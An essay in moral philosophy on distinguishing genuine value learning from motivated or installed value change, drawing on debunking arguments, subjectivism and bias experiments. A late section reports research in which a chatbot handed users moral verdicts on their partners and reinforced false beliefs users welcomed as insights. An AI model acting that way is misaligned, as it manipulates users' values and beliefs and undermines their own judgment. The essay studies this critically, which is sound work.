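This may seem to assume what Street has put in doubt, since evolution would have made us think well of pleasure whether or not it is good. Skarsaune tries to avoid this objection by considering both possibilities. If pleasure is usually good and pain is usually bad, evolution has pushed us roughly towards the truth. If not, most of our values are mistaken, but anyone should accept that, whatever they think about evolution. A realist can therefore accept either result without first showing which is true.

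The reply works better for some values than for others. Skarsaune concedes that evolution may have misled us where pleasure and pain aren't involved, as with the urge to repay harm with harm. But he thinks these influences are weaker, and he points out that Christian ethics rejects that urge. His argument doesn't by itself favour the visiting judge, who responded to suffering, over colleagues who respond to a desire for retribution, and he doesn't say that it does. He claims only that pain is bad for the person who suffers it, and someone who accepts this could still deny that a burglar's pain gives a judge any reason to be lenient.

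Another reply is that evolution and culture may not fully explain our moral beliefs. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* compares moral beliefs with mathematical ones. If people hold some moral beliefs partly because they recognised good reasons for them, an explanation that leaves out those reasons is incomplete, as it would be for a competent mathematician's belief in a theorem. A realist can consistently say this about the visiting judge, but the comparison doesn't show that she recognised any such reasons, and Street would ask how creatures like us came to be able to recognise them.

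### If nothing is valuable independently of our attitudes

Street concludes that we should give up realism. If things are valuable because of our attitudes, there is no independent truth about value for evolution to have led us away from. The objection in a debunking argument is that a value didn't come from tracking the truth, so it seems to have force only against people who think there is an independent truth to track. Kahane points out the strange consequence that a judge could apparently protect her values from such arguments just by changing her mind about the nature of value.

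It would also be hard to say what the paid judge did wrong, or what the visiting judge learned. If mercy becomes valuable for a person as soon as she values it, the drug worked perfectly. Most philosophers who tie value to attitudes avoid this result by appealing to the attitudes people would have under better conditions. The resulting view is called idealizing subjectivism:

> Something is valuable for a person just when, and because, she would value it after an ideal process of reflection.

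The word "because" separates this view from realism. A realist can agree that an ideally informed judge would value mercy, but on the realist's account the judge detects a value that mercy already has, as a good telescope shows the moons of Jupiter. The subjectivist holds that mercy is valuable only because the ideal judge would value it.

The view leaves room for mistakes. A man who dotes on a puppy may not know that it is an unfeeling robot. A woman may be devoted to a political cause only because she wants to impress a friend, and she might drop it in disgust if she realised this. The ambitious judge could be making the same kind of mistake, and a subjectivist can say that she learns something when better information or clearer thinking brings her closer to the values she would hold under ideal conditions.

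### Why idealize?

In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) challenges subjectivists to explain why they idealize, that is, why they want to improve people's attitudes before consulting them. You might change an old watch's battery before relying on it, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch *made* it four o'clock by pointing to four, there would be no reason to repair it. Likewise, if attitudes create value, the natural thing would be to take them as they are. But then it would be good for a woman to marry the high-school sweetheart she longs for, even if the marriage would make her miserable. Subjectivists avoid such results by idealizing, and Enoch suspects that their only reason for doing so is that it gives the answers they want. He is more lenient towards those who admit that they are replacing our ordinary idea of value with a new one.

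Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers with the example of a taste test to find your favourite ice cream. The organisers might have you rinse your mouth between flavours, vary the order, and make sure you are equally hungry each time. They can do all this without knowing which flavour you ought to prefer. The precautions help you find out what each flavour tastes like, which is an ordinary fact rather than a fact about value. In the same way, Sobel argues, subjectivists want people to have accurate information because a desire based on a false picture isn't really a desire for the thing as it is. The woman, for example, wants a marriage that she has imagined.

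Enoch continued the dispute in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, but Sobel's answer seems right as far as it goes. It also explains why visiting prisons is a good way to change one's mind, even if nothing is valuable independently of us. A judge who pictures prison as a dull hotel doesn't favour ten-year sentences as they really are. Sobel's article is about what is good for the person who has the desires, though he thinks his argument extends to her reasons for action.

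This answer is limited where incentives are concerned, because it justifies correcting only a person's understanding of what she values. The ambitious judge may understand prisons and mercy accurately and be wrong only about herself. If she would still value mercy knowing all the facts about it, Sobel's argument gives us no further reason to discount that value. We could add that ideal reflection includes knowing why one holds one's values, but that addition would need its own defence.

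### Which ideal?

A critic who has been drawn to idealizing subjectivism argues that different ideal processes would give one person different values, and that nothing further could make one of them correct. He imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or bad logic, would turn her into an egoist. Before reading it, she thinks of it as brainwashing, but afterwards she would think it had opened her eyes. "Full information" seems to require that her ideal self read it, but the order might matter too, since she might have remained an altruist if she had read some other book first. Sobel had raised a related problem years earlier, that nobody could form an accurate idea of every possible first kiss, because after a few, no kiss would be like a first one.

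The critic extends the idea of full information by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being's favourite world contains intricate patterns of light bouncing between microscopic mirrors. It can't explain to him why this is good, except by a vague comparison with abstract jazz. He would agree with the being if he became it, but he can't tell whether it has understood something he has missed or has just acquired alien values.

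There are a few ways to choose an ideal process of reflection, and each has a problem. The facts don't determine how much weight to give sympathy or consistency. A person's present opinions about reflection may conflict or be mistaken, since some people would like to protect their childhood beliefs from any further evidence. We can't rely on the opinions of their ideal self until we know which self is ideal, and almost any process can produce someone who approves of it. Adding more reflection doesn't settle the choice either. If ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years would be a good standard, it is hard to see why a hundred copies thinking for a million years wouldn't be a better one.

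Perhaps all reasonable processes would lead to the same result. If they don't, a subjectivist can tolerate some vagueness. The critic doubts that any plausible ideal version of himself would devote its life to eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for him to do so. He concludes that in other cases people must partly decide for themselves which ideal to follow.

This seems a fair estimate of what the view can offer. Two ideal versions of the severe judge might start differently, one by listening to prisoners and the other by listening to their victims, though both eventually hear everything. If both end up valuing mercy, a subjectivist can say that a judge who came to value it through better understanding has learned something. If they end up disagreeing, then for the subjectivist there is no fact about which of them is right, so the judge has nothing to learn on that question.

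### Mobs, bullies and trial by combat

We can notice that people sometimes form their values badly without assuming an independent realm of value. In *Moral Inquiry and Mob Psychology*, Lenman (2015) rejects realism and asks whether he can still tell moral inquiry from the contagion of a witch-hunt. He thinks that copying a crowd, seeking popularity, and fearing what Stalin will do if you disagree are plainly bad ways to form beliefs. But he can't start from the easy explanation that these methods don't track the truth.

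Lenman's test case is trial by combat, in which two people fight to settle whether one has wronged the other. He objects that the outcome doesn't depend on anything that matters to the dispute. He contrasts this with Ian, who at thirteen bullies a boy called Mark because Mark's reactions amuse him. By fifteen, Ian has noticed how much distress he caused and no longer thinks it matters whether Mark was funny. Ian has improved because he now pays attention to the right things.

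A critic will ask who decides which things are right. Lenman answers that we do, by moral argument, because no neutral standpoint is available. He also has his own version of debunking. His test, much like Colburn's, is whether a person still holds a value once she knows where it came from. He knows that evolution explains why people love children, and he remains fond of them. But he would give up his disapproval of your cycling if he found out that a hypnotist had caused it by making him feel disgust at a word you had used. This makes Kahane's claim that debunking arguments presuppose independent values look too strong, at least if it covers all criticism of a value's origins. Without realism, we can still criticize a value's origins, but not for failing to track an independent truth.

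The test is weaker than the realist's, however. Someone might learn that she values mercy because of a promotion and calmly stand by that value. Lenman could still object that a promotion has nothing to do with how judges should treat offenders, just as strength in combat has nothing to do with justice. His objection would be a moral claim, which she could dispute.

### Progress without moral facts

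Accounts of moral progress raise the same issue for whole societies. In *Progressive Valuation*, Kitcher argues that people make progress by overcoming deficiencies in their judgments about what to pursue and how to live. He resists the picture of values as things to be discovered. He treats progress as a kind of problem-solving, which can succeed without bringing people closer to a final goal, much as engineers can make bridges safer without having a perfect bridge to copy. Kitcher also requires that the improvement show in how people live, so a change of opinion that affects nobody's conduct doesn't count.

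Kitcher says that progressive change differs from mere change in being justified when people make it and staying justified as inquiry goes on. The methods of justification also develop over time. People reflect on which ways of deciding served them well, turn these into principles, use the principles to revise their values, and sometimes revise the principles as a result.

Kitcher's account gives us a reason to distrust the ambitious judge's method even if her conclusion is good. People have long seen officials adopt opinions that suit their careers, and conflict-of-interest rules are one result. A critic could reply that a society with bad values might develop methods that keep leading people to approve of those values. Kitcher's requirement that justification should last helps only if later inquirers are free to criticize both the values and the methods.

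Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, discusses a common argument that moral progress needs moral facts. According to this argument, societies that once disagreed have come to share many values, and the best explanation is that they have gradually discovered the truth. Sauer, who rejects realism, denies that this convergence happened, because he thinks there is strong evidence that people in different cultures and periods agreed on basic values all along. This removes one argument for moral facts, though a realist could ask why people agreed in the first place.

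Sauer locates progress mainly in institutions, not in individual minds. As societies grow, for example, more people gain the benefits of cooperation on fairer terms, and prejudice against outsiders declines. Such a change can be good even if many people accept it because it suits them. Suppose merchants come to value tolerance because they want foreign customers. On Sauer's account, their city may have made moral progress even though the merchants haven't yet learned the worth of tolerance in the sense that applies to the visiting judge. A society can therefore improve through installed values.

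### What each view can call corruption

On each of these views, some changes of value can count as corruption, but the views differ on what makes a change corrupt. The table extends several of them beyond what their defenders say, since none of the defenders discusses at length values that people adopt for rewards.

| View | What counts as corruption | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Losing sight of what is valuable, or coming to value something for reasons unconnected with its worth | Showing that the critic's own values are connected with worth |
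| Idealizing subjectivism | Moving towards values that one would reject under ideal conditions | A person whose ideal selves disagree |
| Lenman's view | Changing through attention to the wrong things | A dispute about which things are the right ones |
| Kitcher's view | Adopting values whose justification will not last | A change too recent for anyone to know |
| Sauer's view | Losing earlier gains, such as fair institutions | A person whose bad motives support a good institution |

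A realist can say that the paid judge learned nothing, even if mercy is valuable. An idealizing subjectivist may have less reason to object. If the judge would have valued mercy under ideal conditions, the drug gave her a value that good reflection would have produced, although she skipped the reflection.

The views differ most clearly over a society that has become corrupt and is content with it. Suppose that for several generations a country has rewarded people who enjoy humiliating the weak, that everyone there now values doing so, and that no amount of information or careful thought would change their minds. A realist can say that they are all wrong. An idealizing subjectivist has to accept that humiliating the weak is valuable for them, though she can still oppose them on the basis of her own values. Lenman can call them corrupt because they ignore their victims' suffering, and he can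 add that this would be wrong whatever anyone thought of it. But if they disagreed, he and they would each be relying on their own moral outlook.

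## Whether people can tell learning from motivated change in themselves

These accounts of corruption are useful in practice only if people can tell when one applies to them. The ambitious judge can't tell, because she believes that the arguments for mercy won her over, and she would believe the same thing if they really had. The philosophical debate about wrong-kind reasons leaves out a step that may explain her difficulty.

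### How a reward could feel like an argument

People find it hard to take up an attitude directly for the sake of a reward, which is why Schroeder treats ease of motivation as a mark of right-kind reasons. Yet rewards do seem to change what people value, so they must usually do so indirectly. A few people arrange this deliberately, like the paid judge with her drug. For everyone else, a reward may work most easily by making the arguments on the profitable side look better than they are. If so, the difficulty that stops people from openly valuing something for money also hides the money's influence from them, because they notice only that they have become convinced.

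This is a hypothesis about psychology, and the obstacle alone doesn't prove it. Rewards might work mainly through habit or company, as when a few weeks in a pub gave Kubala's Rafael his love of football. But the hypothesis can be tested, because it predicts that people with something to gain will sincerely draw different conclusions from the same evidence, that they will do so because they weigh the arguments differently, and that they won't notice this.

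### A motorcycle accident in Texas

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer tested something close to this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). A motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. Two people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, then had half an hour to agree on a settlement, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. Autor (2006) sets out the rules in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Each $10,000 in the case was worth one real dollar, and delay cost both sides legal fees. If they couldn't agree, the defendant paid the plaintiff what a judge had awarded on the same materials. Before bargaining, each person wrote down what a neutral person would think fair and guessed the judge's award, earning a dollar if the guess was within $5,000.

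The experimenters varied only the order of events. Some pairs learned their roles before they read the case, while others read it and made their two judgments before learning their roles. Everyone had the same stake by the time the bargaining began, but 28 per cent of the pairs who had known their roles while reading failed to settle, against 6 per cent of the others. Knowing their side probably changed what people saw in the testimony. Hard bargaining doesn't explain the difference, since people could bargain equally hard in both conditions, and the bonus gave them a reason to guess honestly.

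Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory for *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, and pairs again settled less often if they knew their roles first. The effect was much smaller, though, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data shifted most of the credibility to there being no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success, which seems generous. Their most relevant estimate is that people's self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounts for the whole influence of roles on settlement. The hypothesis predicts this, but that influence may be slight. In the original design, people rated the arguments after they had bargained. If Hippel and Hoeppner kept that order, a failed negotiation might have hardened people's ratings, so the ratings may not have caused the failure.

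Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, also review a field study of real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which found a bias similar to that of students playing a game. Babcock and Loewenstein attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. According to Stark and Milyavsky, earlier research found that lawyers and law students also tend to judge fairness in a self-serving way when they represent a client.

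Deciding what is fair in one lawsuit is very different from caring about mercy for its own sake. The experiments were also short, and the winnings were small. They support the hypothesis about judgments of fairness, but they don't establish how far it extends to the feelings and habits that are also part of valuing something.

### Warnings and lists of weaknesses

Babcock and Loewenstein tried to reduce the bias by telling people about it, but this changed neither its size nor the number of settlements. People who had heard about the bias expected to find it in their opponents but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

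*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) used the same motorcycle case to test another remedy. Forty-nine pairs of business students bargained for points towards their course grades. In about half the pairs, both students first had to list the weaknesses of their own case.

| | No list (26 pairs) | List of weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
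| Average amount by which the plaintiff's prediction of the award exceeded the defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The first row compares nine failures with one, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The instructions also told plaintiffs that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect, and told defendants that judges often award more than defendants expect. Some students may have adjusted their guesses accordingly. But warnings alone had already failed, and Babcock and colleagues point out that other researchers had reduced overconfidence in a similar way, by asking people for reasons against their own predictions.

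If listing weaknesses does work, that supports the hypothesis, because the list changes which arguments people attend to without changing their incentives. The students wanted good grades just as much after writing it. They had apparently been neglecting evidence already available to them.

Giving people more to read may make their judgments more biased. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) reports two bargaining experiments in which extra background information made judgments of fairness more self-serving. Similarly, a conscientious judge who hopes for promotion and resolves to read everything about mercy before making up her mind may only be giving herself more material to use selectively.

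### Principles chosen to fit the case

People also have motives besides money for reaching a moral conclusion. In *The Motivated Use of Moral Principles*, Eric Luis Uhlmann, David Pizarro and colleagues (2009) asked Americans whether it was permissible to kill one innocent man to save a larger number of people. The man had a stereotypically white name, Chip Ellsworth III, for some participants and a stereotypically black name, Tyrone Payton, for others. Liberals were more willing to endorse sacrificing Chip than Tyrone, while more conservative participants showed no such difference. But in a study about war, conservatives were more willing to accept the unintended killing of civilians if the civilians were Iraqi rather than American, and liberals showed no significant difference.

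Uhlmann and colleagues also showed some people both versions of the first case. Liberals again favoured sacrificing Chip if his version came first, but they then gave the same answer about the second man as they had about the first. They evidently thought they were applying a general principle and felt bound to apply it consistently. So they were sincere about the principle, even though they had picked it partly because of whom it would kill. A person who saw only one version would have had no inconsistency to notice, because the bias appears only when we compare people who saw different names.

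The final study in the series used subtle prompts meant to make participants feel patriotic or multicultural, and found that these affected which principle they endorsed. I put less weight on this study because many experiments that rely on such prompts have failed to replicate.

### Defending an answer you never gave

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) describes a way to check whether the thoughtful reasons someone gives for a moral view had anything to do with her coming to hold it.

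Researchers asked 160 people to fill in a two-page survey on moral questions. One statement was that the government should be forbidden to carry out large-scale surveillance of e-mail and internet traffic. As people turned the page, a hidden patch of paper came away and exposed a version with "permitted" in place of "forbidden", but their ratings stayed the same. Someone who had strongly opposed surveillance now seemed to have strongly supported it. The researchers reversed two statements in this way and then asked people to explain their answers. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one of the reversed answers as their own, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view on at least one statement.

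The experiment shows that people can sincerely give reasons for a moral position when those reasons can't have been what led them to it. It doesn't show that rewards produce rationalization, because nobody gained anything by defending the wrong answer. One can object that some participants had no firm opinion to begin with, or reasonably trusted the paper more than their memory. That may well be true, but many people who come to value something new also start without a firm opinion.

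People can also adopt an opinion after mistakenly defending it as their own. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg and colleagues used the same kind of trick on political questions. When asked again, participants gave views closer to the answers they had mistakenly defended, and the shift was still there a week later. At that point, they could have told us what they thought and why, and we would have had no reason to doubt them.

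### Trolleys in a different order

Professional philosophers are trained to examine arguments, which might help them resist irrelevant influences. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, 2012) compared more than three hundred philosophers with other academics and people outside universities. Participants judged a series of moral puzzles in varying order. In one well-known pair, you can save five people from a runaway trolley either by pushing a man into its path or by pulling a switch that sends it towards one man on another track. People who consider the push first are more inclined to judge the two actions alike.

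The order of the puzzles affected the philosophers about as much as it affected everyone else. It also affected which principles they endorsed afterwards, such as the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. A philosopher in this position would presumably think she had drawn the principle from the cases, and not suspect that she would have been less likely to accept it if she had seen them in another order.

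In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case. This didn't reduce the effects. They were also no smaller among philosophers who said they had already had a stable opinion on the issue or were experts on it.

The order of two puzzles isn't an incentive. These puzzles are also famous because people waver over them, so philosophers may be steadier about whether torture is wrong. But the results undermine one reply to the hypothesis, that a careful person would notice if something irrelevant were shaping her judgment, because these philosophers were careful and were thinking about their own subject.

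### What an argument did to lunch

None of this shows that moral argument is always a cover for other motives. The best evidence that it can change conduct comes from university canteens. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a video, and attended one 50-minute discussion. Later, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group.

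Students might say this to please a teacher, so the researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among purchases large enough to be a meal, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group.

The same researchers repeated the exercise with 730 students in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*. This time everyone read the argument for vegetarianism, and only half saw a film with footage from factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, whether or not students saw the film. For the 113 students whose receipts were available, the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent, while it held steady in a comparison group who had not had the lesson. The film may have contributed to the change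 in purchases, but the argument and discussion seem to account for most of the change in opinion.

These students had little to gain by changing. Most of them had been buying meat, and those who liked it had an incentive to find the argument weak. The hypothesis that rewards work by making convenient arguments look good doesn't explain why some of them accepted an inconvenient one. Social approval might explain part of it, although a student buying lunch on her own has no teacher to impress. So argument can move people against their interests, at least a little and for a while. Most of the meat-eaters probably went on eating meat, some perhaps for good reasons and others just because they liked it.

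The receipts show that an argument can change what people do even when they aren't rewarded for it. But the students can't have learned that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong unless it is wrong, and the receipts can't settle that.

### Feelings that learn from feedback

Peter Railton's *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014) offers a reason to trust some changes in feeling that people can't put into words. He argues that our emotional responses belong to a system that learns by forming expectations about how good or bad things will be, comparing them with what happens, and adjusting. An experienced nurse's unease about a patient may reflect hundreds of earlier cases even if she can't say what is wrong. In *Moral Learning* (2017), Railton develops the idea that people acquire moral understanding much as they acquire other kinds of knowledge.

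A simple rule from research on learning shows how this could work. Let *v* be how good a person expects some kind of action to be, *r* how good it turns out to be, and *a* a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast she learns. After each experience,

new *v* = *v* + *a* × (*r* − *v*).

Suppose a severe judge expects leniency to go badly and gives it 2 out of 10. She tries it, the offender finds work and keeps out of trouble, and the outcome strikes her as an 8. If *a* is ¼, her expectation rises to 2 + ¼ × 6 = 3.5. After a dozen such cases she will feel quite differently about leniency, with good reason, even if she has never read an argument for it.

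But the rule works the same way wherever the 8 came from. If what felt good was a friendly word from the promotion committee, her expectation still rises to 3.5. Over time she will come to feel warmly about leniency, and she won't be able to tell from the feeling whether offenders or committee members produced it. Railton's account gives us a reason to trust feelings that have developed through contact with what matters, but it doesn't give the person who has them an easy way to check that they developed like that.

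His account also suggests a second way for a reward to go unnoticed, one that doesn't involve arguments. It is probably best to apply the hypothesis about rationalization to the judgments involved in valuing, and something like this rule to the feelings.

### Moral learning in conversations with a chatbot

Researchers in two recent studies had to distinguish learning from distortion in practice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) analyzed about 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. The researchers wanted to know how often a conversation might lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values.

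Anthropic used a small language model to filter out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as requests for help with code, and a larger one to rate the remaining 110,233. A conversation was rated as having severe potential to distort value judgments if the user systematically left moral judgments to the chatbot. Typically, users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong, and the chatbot replied with verdicts on their partners, such as "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users rarely pushed back. Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 2,100 conversations were severe cases and about 1 in 70 were milder ones.

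The researchers wrote separate instructions for recognising actual, as opposed to potential, distortion. A conversation counted only if the user had adopted a value from the chatbot and later expressed regret or discomfort about it, or disowned it, because of the chatbot's influence. The instructions excluded "genuine moral learning", in which a user thinks over what the chatbot has said, integrates it, and feels that the new view represents her values, and they listed signs of legitimate development. Suppose the ambitious judge had discussed the arguments for mercy with a chatbot during the months when the promotion was on her mind.

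| Sign of legitimate development | Would the ambitious judge show it? |
|---|---|
| She engages actively and pushes back before reaching her view | Yes, since she used to find the arguments weak |
| She feels clarity or relief | Very likely |
| Her new view fits her deeper values as she describes them | Yes, by her own description |
| She says "I've decided", not "you convinced me" | Yes |

She passes easily. Apart from pushing back, these signs are mostly reports of how the change feels, and if rewards work by making arguments look better, motivated change will feel the same as learning. The signs identify people who resent having been talked into something, whose complaints deserve attention, but they can't identify anyone who is delighted to have been talked into it.

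In the main sample, the researchers found no cases of actual value distortion. They warn against reading this as good news, because people may regret a change without telling the chatbot, or may never realise that it happened. They also saw only single conversations, so they would have missed a user who had second thoughts a month later. They checked the general severity ratings against a human's on 50 conversations, and 96 per cent came within one level, but they found no positive example on which to test the instructions for actual value distortion. It is therefore unclear whether there were no cases in the sample or the method failed to detect them.

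A comparison with false beliefs suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. The instructions counted a user's beliefs as distorted if the user had come to believe something false, or had become surer of it, and said so. They didn't require regret. On this standard, 0.048 per cent of conversations, roughly 700 in the sample, showed actual distortion. Most of these users expressed no regret and went on believing. They said things like "you've opened my eyes", which is also how people describe an insight. If the researchers had required regret here too, they would have missed most of the cases. They had no agreed list of truths to check values against, so for values they relied on how users felt.

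Approval ratings are consistent with this. In a separate sample of more than half a million conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got higher approval than average. Approval was below average when the classifier flagged actual distortion of values, which is unsurprising because it flagged only conversations in which users expressed regret.

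The researchers relied on users' own standards on principle. They think each person must discover her values for herself, and that a chatbot that substitutes its judgment for hers risks disempowering her, even if the aim is to help her. That policy is sensible for a company whose chatbot talks to millions of people who disagree about ethics. But under it, "genuine moral learning" means something closer to a change the person accepts as her own, whether or not what she now values is worth valuing.

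### Who should get the kidney?

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people for their moral preferences several times, whereas engineers who want a computer system to follow such preferences usually ask once. In each session, participants decided 60 times which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how long they had waited, how much they used to drink and how many years of life they stood to gain. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the details rearranged so that people wouldn't remember them. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks.

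Someone who saw a pair ten times and chose the same patient eight times would have an instability of 20 per cent. Average instability ranged from about 6 per cent on the easy pairs to 20 per cent on the hard ones. People were also less stable if they took more features into account and, to a modest degree, if they spent longer deciding, so a changed answer isn't necessarily careless.

Keswani and colleagues call a change legitimate if it comes from greater exposure and reflection, or from adopting new values. They consider a change morally arbitrary if it comes from tiredness, wandering attention or the time of day, and think a system should ignore it. But both kinds can look the same in the data. Many participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers the better guide, or they may have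 been getting tired and taking short cuts, which would favour the earlier ones. Another 153 people were unstable both in their answers and in the overall pattern behind them. They might have been answering almost at random, or treating each pair of patients as a new and difficult problem.

The researchers conclude that one can't tell from choices alone which changes are legitimate, and that future studies should collect people's reasons too. Reasons would help in some cases, such as when a participant says that she had misread "years on the waiting list". But Hall and colleagues' survey shows that people can give good reasons for an answer they never gave. A participant whose answers changed only because she was tired might sincerely explain that she had come to see how little a patient's drinking matters.

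The study provides a baseline for judging motivated change. If a person's answers to hard moral questions vary by up to a fifth with no incentive, then one changed answer after a reward appears is weak evidence that the reward caused it. The study doesn't test motivated change itself, because nobody paid the participants to favour one patient over another. It also covers only laypeople making imaginary decisions over a period of days.

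### Checks that don't rely on feeling convinced

Several of these experiments detect bias by reversing what people stand to gain and seeing whether their judgment shifts too. Babcock and colleagues describe an early example by David Messick and Keith Sentis. Participants were told that one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten, and were asked what the ten-hour worker should get. Those who imagined working the ten hours themselves said $35.24 on average, while those who imagined working the seven said $30.29. The $4.95 gap measures the bias without anyone having to know the fair payment. This makes the method especially useful for studying values, since people seldom agree on the right answer.

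The same method could work for judges. Suppose one region promotes merciful judges and another promotes severe ones. If judges in each region come to find the locally rewarded arguments compelling, the rewards probably explain much of the change. If judges in both regions become more merciful, those in the severe region are moving against their interests, as the students did when they ate less meat, and the arguments explain more of the change.

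Unfortunately, this is evidence about groups rather than individuals. The ambitious judge can't live through the same months again with the incentive reversed. She can imagine it, and perhaps she should, but she would be predicting what she would have thought by using the same judgment that is in question.

Judging blind is more practical for an individual. In the motorcycle experiment, people who formed their view before learning their side were less biased even after they learned it. The designers had expected this because they thought it was easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise a fair estimate already made. A judge could write down what she thinks of the arguments for mercy before she finds out what the committee wants. Hippel and Hoeppner's replication found a smaller effect, which is a reason not to expect too much from this method. It also doesn't help someone who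 already knows what the committee wants.

The judge could then ask someone with nothing to gain. The evidence that this helps is mostly indirect. If having a stake distorts people's judgment, people without one should be free of that distortion, but they may have others. The philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study had no stake in the trolley problems, but the order of the problems still swayed them. It would be sensible to consult several people and give them the arguments in different orders. They should see the arguments themselves, because the judge's summary will probably favour the side she has come to like.

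Sincerity and a sense of insight have no comparable support as signs of learning. People who have really learned something usually have both, so neither is a bad sign. But people also have both when they defend answers they never gave or thank a chatbot for an insight that is really a delusion. In the earlier calculation about the promotion, a feeling that learners and rationalizers are about equally likely to have would not change the odds.

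The ambitious judge won't find out what changed her mind by asking herself how convinced she is. She would do better to show a colleague who is about to retire the arguments that persuaded her and the strongest objections to mercy. If the colleague also finds the case for mercy strong, the judge has a reason to keep her new value that doesn't depend on why she first adopted it. If the colleague finds the case weak, the judge should take that seriously, however convincing it seems to her.

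## Whether the distinction can guide a long reflection

The ambitious judge can consult a colleague who is about to retire and so has nothing to gain. A long reflection may have nobody like that, because everyone would take part, and the people checking each other's reasoning would have grown up with the same rewards and fashions. Using the distinction between right-kind and wrong-kind reasons to guide such a period also goes beyond what writers on either subject have claimed.

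### From ten thousand years to a few months

In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, MacAskill described the long reflection as perhaps ten billion people spending ten thousand years debating what is valuable, with far better technology and knowledge than we have. He thought this delay would be trivial if humanity might last for billions of years.

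Ord developed the proposal in his book *The Precipice* and later clarified it in a comment on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction*. He meant the reflection to happen before anyone built superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans in every field, and he thinks MacAskill meant this too. People would postpone only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or settling the galaxy, and would keep adopting ordinary inventions. Ord would ideally allow thousands of years for the reflection. He calculates that humanity could wait at most millions of years before losing an appreciable part of its future.

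The long reflection is still a proposal, and MacAskill now treats it as one version of something broader. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines a viatopia as an intermediate society that is on course for something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. Such a society might keep many options open, encourage people to reflect on their values, and organise debate so that better arguments win over time. To tell whether better arguments were winning, people would need something like the distinction between right-kind and wrong-kind reasons, since a worse argument can also win if people benefit from accepting it.

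Expectations about how long the reflection would take have changed even more. In *How long is the long reflection?*, Torges (2026) has the impression that people in the field now seriously consider that it might last only weeks or months, because AI systems would do most of the thinking.

### Learning and becoming

Torges thinks these short estimates come from confusing two processes, learning and becoming. Learning, for Torges, means forming more accurate beliefs where there is a fact of the matter. AI could speed this up enormously by producing evidence and arguments. People could accept the results at once, as they already accept the word of experts, and take longer to understand them. Becoming means changing what you value and how you decide.

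Suppose an AI system runs many simulations of you and reports that, if you reflected long enough, you would value a certain crystalline structure above everything else. You might believe the report and still not care about the structure. Torges argues that you could acquire the value only through the experience and practice that lead to it, which take something like a human lifetime.

The AI could not speed up your own reflection by predicting your choice. In a note to the essay in Forethought's newsletter *ForeWord* (2026), Torges goes through the possibilities. Perhaps only one prediction would still be true after you had heard it. Then either you would have made that choice anyway, or hearing the prediction caused you to make it. Perhaps you would defy any prediction, in which case the AI can tell you nothing true about your choice. Or several predictions might each come true once you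 had heard them, so that you would grow cynical if the AI said you would and generous if it said that instead. The AI would then be making your choice for you by deciding which prediction to tell you.

Torges uses "learning" in a narrower sense than the one applied to the four judges. A judge who accepts on good authority that mercy is worth valuing has learned something in Torges's sense, but she doesn't have a learned value yet, because she doesn't appreciate what makes mercy worthwhile. The visiting judge's change in the prisons would count as "becoming". In these terms, Torges claims that AI can quickly give people right-kind reasons but can't do the appreciating for them.

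That seems right, though Torges probably overestimates how long appreciation takes. The visiting judge might have changed in a single afternoon, and some students changed their minds about factory farming after an article and a fifty-minute discussion. But the paid judge's drug worked overnight, and technology might make installing values quick while learning them remained fairly slow. If a whole society announced after a month that it had finished reflecting and now held quite different values, we could reasonably suspect that people had deferred to machines or had their values installed.

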